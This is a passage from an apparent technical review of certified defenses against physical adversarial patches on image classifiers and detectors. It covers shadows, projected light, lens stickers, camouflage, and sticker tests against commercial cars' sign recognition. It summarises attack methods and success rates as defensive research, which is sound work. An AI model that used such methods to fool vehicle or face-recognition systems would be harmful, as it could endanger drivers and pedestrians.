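The headline figures don't show how often this happens. Speed-limit signs make up 651 of the 2,000 test images. The other 1,349 are 67.5% of the total, so a model could reach 60.0% certified accuracy without certifying a single speed-limit sign. It probably did certify some, since the small network's errors no longer peaked at the centre after retraining. But Saxena and colleagues don't break down the retrained networks' certified accuracy by type of sign.

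Researchers could test whether a network relies on the scenery by hiding all the digits and comparing its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common speed limit. They could also edit each photograph to show a different limit against the same background. If the test set contained both versions of every photograph, and two patches could together cover all the pixels that differ between them, no defense could certify more than half of the images. A network that scored well on the original photographs but certified almost none of the edited ones would be relying on the scenery.

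## Physical changes that a patch certificate does not cover

A patch certificate holds only if every pixel outside the patch keeps the value it would have had without the attack. A shadow across a sign or a film on the camera lens can change those pixels. The classifier may still give the right answer, but the certificate no longer guarantees it.

Run-time certificates have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues also assume that only a single patch has altered the image, so if a shadow makes the system classify a stop sign as "yield", MRCert may certify "yield".

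### Light, shadows and films on the lens

An attacker can change how a sign looks without touching it. Wei and colleagues describe attacks that project patterns onto signs, control the shape and colour of reflected light, or use infrared light that people can't see.

Another attack casts a triangular shadow. It searches for the most harmful corner positions and darkens the pixels inside the triangle by an amount based on photographs of real shadows. Wei and colleagues report a success rate of 95%. A sharp-edged shadow changes only one region, so it is formally a patch, but often a very large one. Any upright rectangle around a triangle has at least twice the triangle's area, so to cover a shadow over an eighth of the image, a certificate for upright rectangles has to allow a patch over at least a quarter of it. PatchCleanser certified only 20.5% of ImageNet photographs against a square covering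 a quarter of the image.

Such a certificate also proves far more than is needed for a shadow, because it covers every possible value of every pixel in the rectangle, while the shadow is fully described by six coordinates and a degree of darkness. A proof designed for shadows could cover far fewer changes, like the one for the sunbeam on the German stop sign.

Other light attacks don't fit into a compact region. A laser beam can appear as a bright line across the whole picture, which is as hard to cover with a patch as a long diagonal scratch. Wei and colleagues also describe a flickering LED meant to mislead systems that recognise actions in video. It adds the same colour shift to every pixel in a frame, and the shift changes from frame to frame. No patch certificate covers this attack, but an L-infinity certificate could if the shift were small enough.

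*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a coloured triangle of light. Nine numbers describe the triangle's position, size, shape and colour. The search tries 50 triangles at a time, combines and varies the best ones, and continues for up to 200 rounds. On 300 photographs, the attack reduced the accuracy of four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text labels, from between 93% and 98% to between 11% and 36%. The triangles in this test were added digitally, but an attacker can produce a similar one with a torch, a coloured plastic sheet and a cut-out template.

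The triangle had to fit inside a circle whose radius was at most a fifth of the image's side, so in a 224 by 224 photograph it could be up to about 90 pixels wide and cover about 5% of the area. A certificate for a 32 by 32 patch wouldn't cover the larger triangles, but one for a 90 by 90 patch would cover all of them, at least in the digital test. With a real torch, some light also reflects onto nearby surfaces, and the camera may adjust its exposure, which changes the brightness of the whole picture.

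The same altered photographs also lowered larger models' caption scores, by about 15% for one model and 28% for another. The classification certificates described so far require the answer to stay exactly the same, so they don't apply to captions. A certificate for captions would first need a definition of which differently worded captions count as equivalent.

An attacker can also tamper with the camera. Wei and colleagues describe an attack aimed at Tesla's Autopilot that uses translucent stickers on the lens to blur part of the view. A sticker on the lens is far out of focus, so its effect fades out over many pixels. The patch set allows half-transparent changes, so a certificate would cover the sticker if everything it altered, including the faded edge, fitted inside the allowed square. This attacker needs access to the car instead of the sign, but the sticker then affects the view of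 every sign the car passes.

### Clothing, camouflage and worn signs

Adversarial clothing covers much of a person, so a mask large enough to hide it leaves a detector with little more than a head, hands and legs. Adversarial camouflage can cover an entire car, and masking it would then leave no part of the car visible to the detector.

No defense could certify the painted car, because one of the images the certificate would have to cover shows only the empty road behind it. Real paint can't make a car disappear from every direction. Wei and colleagues note that most studies of car camouflage used simulators or toy cars, and that one pattern covering the full vehicle had limited effect in the real world. So the lack of a certificate doesn't mean that the attack works well.

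Weather can also change a whole sign. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on clean and damaged signs to represent damage such as cracks, fading, rust and dirt as a list of numbers. They then adjusted those numbers until a classifier mislabelled the sign, and they report success in digital and physical tests. The generator redraws the whole sign, so it can change any pixel. Fading alone alters most of a sign, which is more than a small patch or an L0 ball with a useful radius allows.

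Irshad and colleagues argue that wear is more common and lasts longer than shadows or laser light. That is true of ordinary damage, but they searched for damage patterns that fool a network, and weathering isn't directed toward such patterns. An attacker would have to reproduce the pattern by hand. Their method may be more useful for defense, since training on the damaged images made a classifier better at recognizing signs with real damage.

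### Blurred edges and readable text

Even an ordinary sticker changes a few pixels outside its outline. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) explains that resizing an image mixes neighbouring colours, as does viewing a patch from further away. Suppose a black sticker covers the right half of a white row, giving pixel values of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. If each pixel takes the average of itself and its two neighbours, the row becomes 1, 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0, 0. The third pixel changes even though it is outside the sticker. If blur and resizing together reach two pixels beyond each edge, a square sticker 32 pixels wide affects a square 36 pixels wide, and the defender can certify that larger size. PatchCleanser's masks would be only three pixels wider, and its certified accuracy on ImageNet would probably fall by less than three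 points.

A patch certificate covers readable text without any extra allowance. The patch set includes stickers with the word "toaster" on them as well as patterns of coloured noise, so the certificate applies to both, even if the classifier has learned to recognise written words.

### Patches that no printer could produce

The patch set also contains many images that a real sticker could never produce. The attacker may set each pixel to an exact value, but printing distorts colours, as Sharif and colleagues found. Distance also removes detail, so a fine checkerboard looks uniformly grey once each camera pixel covers several of its squares.

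The freedom to change the patch between frames may matter more. Let S be the printed pattern and cₜ(S) its appearance to the camera in frame t, after all effects of distance, angle and light. With rₜ again equal to 0 inside the patch and 1 outside it, a camera approaching the sticker records

x′ₜ = rₜ ⊙ xₜ + (1 − rₜ) ⊙ cₜ(S).

The same sticker S has to work in every frame. A separate certificate for each frame allows unrelated pixels each time, as if the attacker could replace the sticker between frames with one designed for that view.

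Screens remove some of these limits. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed patches on a phone that the user held near their mouth in front of a commercial face-recognition camera. Five volunteers each tried five patches five times. Without access to the camera's network, the attack prevented correct recognition in 48% of attempts, or 56% when the researchers required the pattern to be smooth. They had argued that a screen makes smoothness unnecessary, so the higher success rate for smooth patterns is a little surprising. Patches from three earlier methods succeeded in 24% to 28% of attempts on the same phone.

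Each phone patch was fixed in advance, and making a set of them took between ten minutes and an hour. The experiment doesn't show that anyone can compute a new patch for each frame. But a phone could switch between several prepared patches as the view changed, so this part of the patch set isn't entirely unrealistic.

### Real patches at different distances and angles

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. They designed each patch with full access to the classifier, to produce one particular wrong label, and took about 305 photographs of each object. The attack succeeded in 45.3% of them overall, but the rate depended strongly on the position of the camera:

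| Distance | Viewing angle under 15° | 15° to 45° | 45° or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | no results |

The patches were clearly less effective at greater distances. The effect of viewing angle is less clear, because at steep angles the patches almost always failed at close range but not between one and three metres.

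Yuan and Zhang also pasted the same patches digitally into images of the objects, adjusting the perspective to match each photograph. For steep views at close range, the pasted patches succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the printed ones. In six of the other seven combinations of distance and angle, the printed patches succeeded more often. Digital tests of a fixed patch can therefore overestimate or underestimate the physical threat. A certificate doesn't require simulating the patch accurately, because it covers whatever the patch looks like to the camera, as long as the changed region fits within the certificate's limits.

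To test patches against person detectors, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and took 540 phone pictures at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from various angles and under five levels of light. The patches became less effective as the distance increased, with average precision for people rising from 60% to 85%. They were also less effective in brighter light. Defenses scored 30 to 50 points lower when the camera was within about 30 degrees of the front than at other angles. With an average of only 18 pictures per patch, the experiment can't reliably separate the effects of distance, angle and light.

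Bagley and colleagues controlled the conditions more tightly. They displayed patches on a flat screen in front of life-size cardboard figures of celebrities, so that every patch appeared in the same position. They filmed the figures from 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above or below. For comparison, they used a blank screen and random noise.

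The patches generally became less effective with distance, though with large, irregular jumps. They tended to work best from straight ahead, but some remained effective at extreme angles. Detection without an adversarial patch also became less reliable with distance, so when a detector misses a distant person, the patch isn't necessarily the cause. Bagley and colleagues also physically tested the patches on detectors other than the one they had designed them for, but considered the results too poor to report. In digital tests, the same patches had transferred fairly well to some other detectors.

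### Printed stickers against commercial cars

An attacker usually can't inspect the network in a commercial car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs (2019)* reported that printed signs could consistently fool one commercial car's recognition system in real driving, without access to its network. These were complete signs with an altered surface, so the change was much larger than a small sticker.

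Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from well-known brands. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a sign-recognition system, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. They designed the stickers using two publicly available detectors and put them on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. They drove towards the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, three times for each combination.

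Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. In 28 of them, the attack failed every time. In the other two, both involving the same car and stop signs, it succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar networks. The attack with the highest original success rate, 89.8%, failed in every run.

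Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was partly responsible. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, stickers have to work every time the system might detect it. If the car checks ten times and the stickers work with probability 0.9 each time, independently, they hide the sign for the whole approach with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. Real frames resemble each other, so the checks are not independent and the actual figure would differ.

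Memory has the opposite effect on attacks that make the system detect a sign that isn't there. A fake sign with a 10% chance of success at each of the ten checks would succeed at least once in 65% of approaches, and the system would then keep the sign in memory until the car had passed it.

When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for a car's memory of signs, some reported success rates of about 50–90% fell to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker had full access to the detector. But memory can't explain all the failed attacks on real cars. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and both successful attacks were against a car with memory. The stickers more likely failed on the car without memory because they didn't transfer well to its unknown network.

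This is reassuring about stickers made without access to the car, but a determined attacker could buy or rent the same model and try many designs. The two successful attacks worked in every run, although one method had transferred to unfamiliar networks in fewer than 20% of its original tests. Three runs at 5 mph are also weak evidence of how the attacks would perform in normal traffic.

Certificates for single frames are more valuable against hiding attacks when a car stores the signs it detects, because guaranteed detection in one frame keeps the sign in memory for the rest of the approach. However, a single false detection is enough to store a false sign, and DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker don't rule out such detections.

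### The cost of allowing impossible patches

One can see the gap between the patch set and real stickers as a safety margin. Within the size limit, poor printing, distance and glare can only reduce what an attacker can make appear inside the patch, so the certificate remains valid without a model of the printer or the weather.

A photograph fails certification if the proof can't rule out every patch, including those no printer could produce. Many photographs without certificates may therefore be safe from every real sticker, and counting them as failures arguably makes certified accuracy lower than it needs to be.

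The first view seems closer to the truth for unprintable colours. Allowing only printable colours wouldn't let PatchCleanser or the column vote certify any more photographs, because neither certificate depends on the colours inside the patch. Interval bounds do depend on them, so a narrower range of colours would make the bounds tighter, but this method doesn't scale to large photographs.

Excluding unprintable colours might not remove many dangerous patches. Yuan and Zhang designed patches with varying penalties on colours that a printer can't reproduce, and tested them in computer reconstructions of real scenes. Even the strongest penalty hardly changed where the attacks succeeded, and a penalty on the patch's L2 norm also had little effect. They didn't print these variants, so the evidence concerns the choice of colours more than the printing process.

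Optimising the pattern over changes of perspective, rotation and scale helped their attacks most. Without this step, a patch almost never worked outside the view it was designed for. This suggests that having to use one pattern in all frames restricts a real attacker far more than the choice of colours does. A certificate that accounted for this restriction might prove that no single sticker can hide a sign during an entire approach, even if a different sticker could hide it in each frame. The proof would need bounds on how a sticker's appearance changes from frame to frame, and an error in those bounds would invalidate the certificate.

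The defenses also differ in their drawbacks. PatchCleanser barely lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet, so a defender loses very little in ordinary use even if most of the allowed patches are impossible. Its main drawbacks are the extra computation and the certificates it fails to issue. The column vote is harder to justify because its clean accuracy was about ten points lower than that of the masking defenses in Zhou and colleagues' comparison.

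### Certified defenses have mostly faced digital patches

A limited search found no test of a certified defense against printed patches. The study by Zheng and colleagues came closest. It included physical experiments, but it reports results for its two certified defenses only on digital patches. With one patch per scene and a standard detector, the average precision for detecting people was 32.2 without a defense, 68.5 with DetectorGuard and 69.2 with ObjectSeeker. The best uncertified defense reached 87.4. Zhou and colleagues likewise used digital patches to test MRCert.

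Uncertified defenses have undergone more physical testing, with mixed results. *PAD* (2024) introduced a defense that finds and removes patches without knowing their size or appearance in advance. It reduced the attack's success rate to 2.27% on APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs of printed patches that make detectors report objects that aren't there. PAD was also among the best defenses in Zheng and colleagues' digital tests, but several others did better in their physical experiment. PAD often misidentified people as patches and removed them.

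A physical test can show how often real stickers violate a certificate's assumptions. A researcher could photograph a sign from a fixed position, attach a sticker of the certified size, photograph the sign again in the same light, and compare the pictures to see how far the changes extend beyond the expected square. If the defense certified the first picture but misclassified the second, the proof would still hold, so something other than the allowed patch must have changed, such as the exposure or the camera's position. Repeating the test with many signs, cameras and lighting conditions would show how much larger than the sticker the certified patch needs to be.
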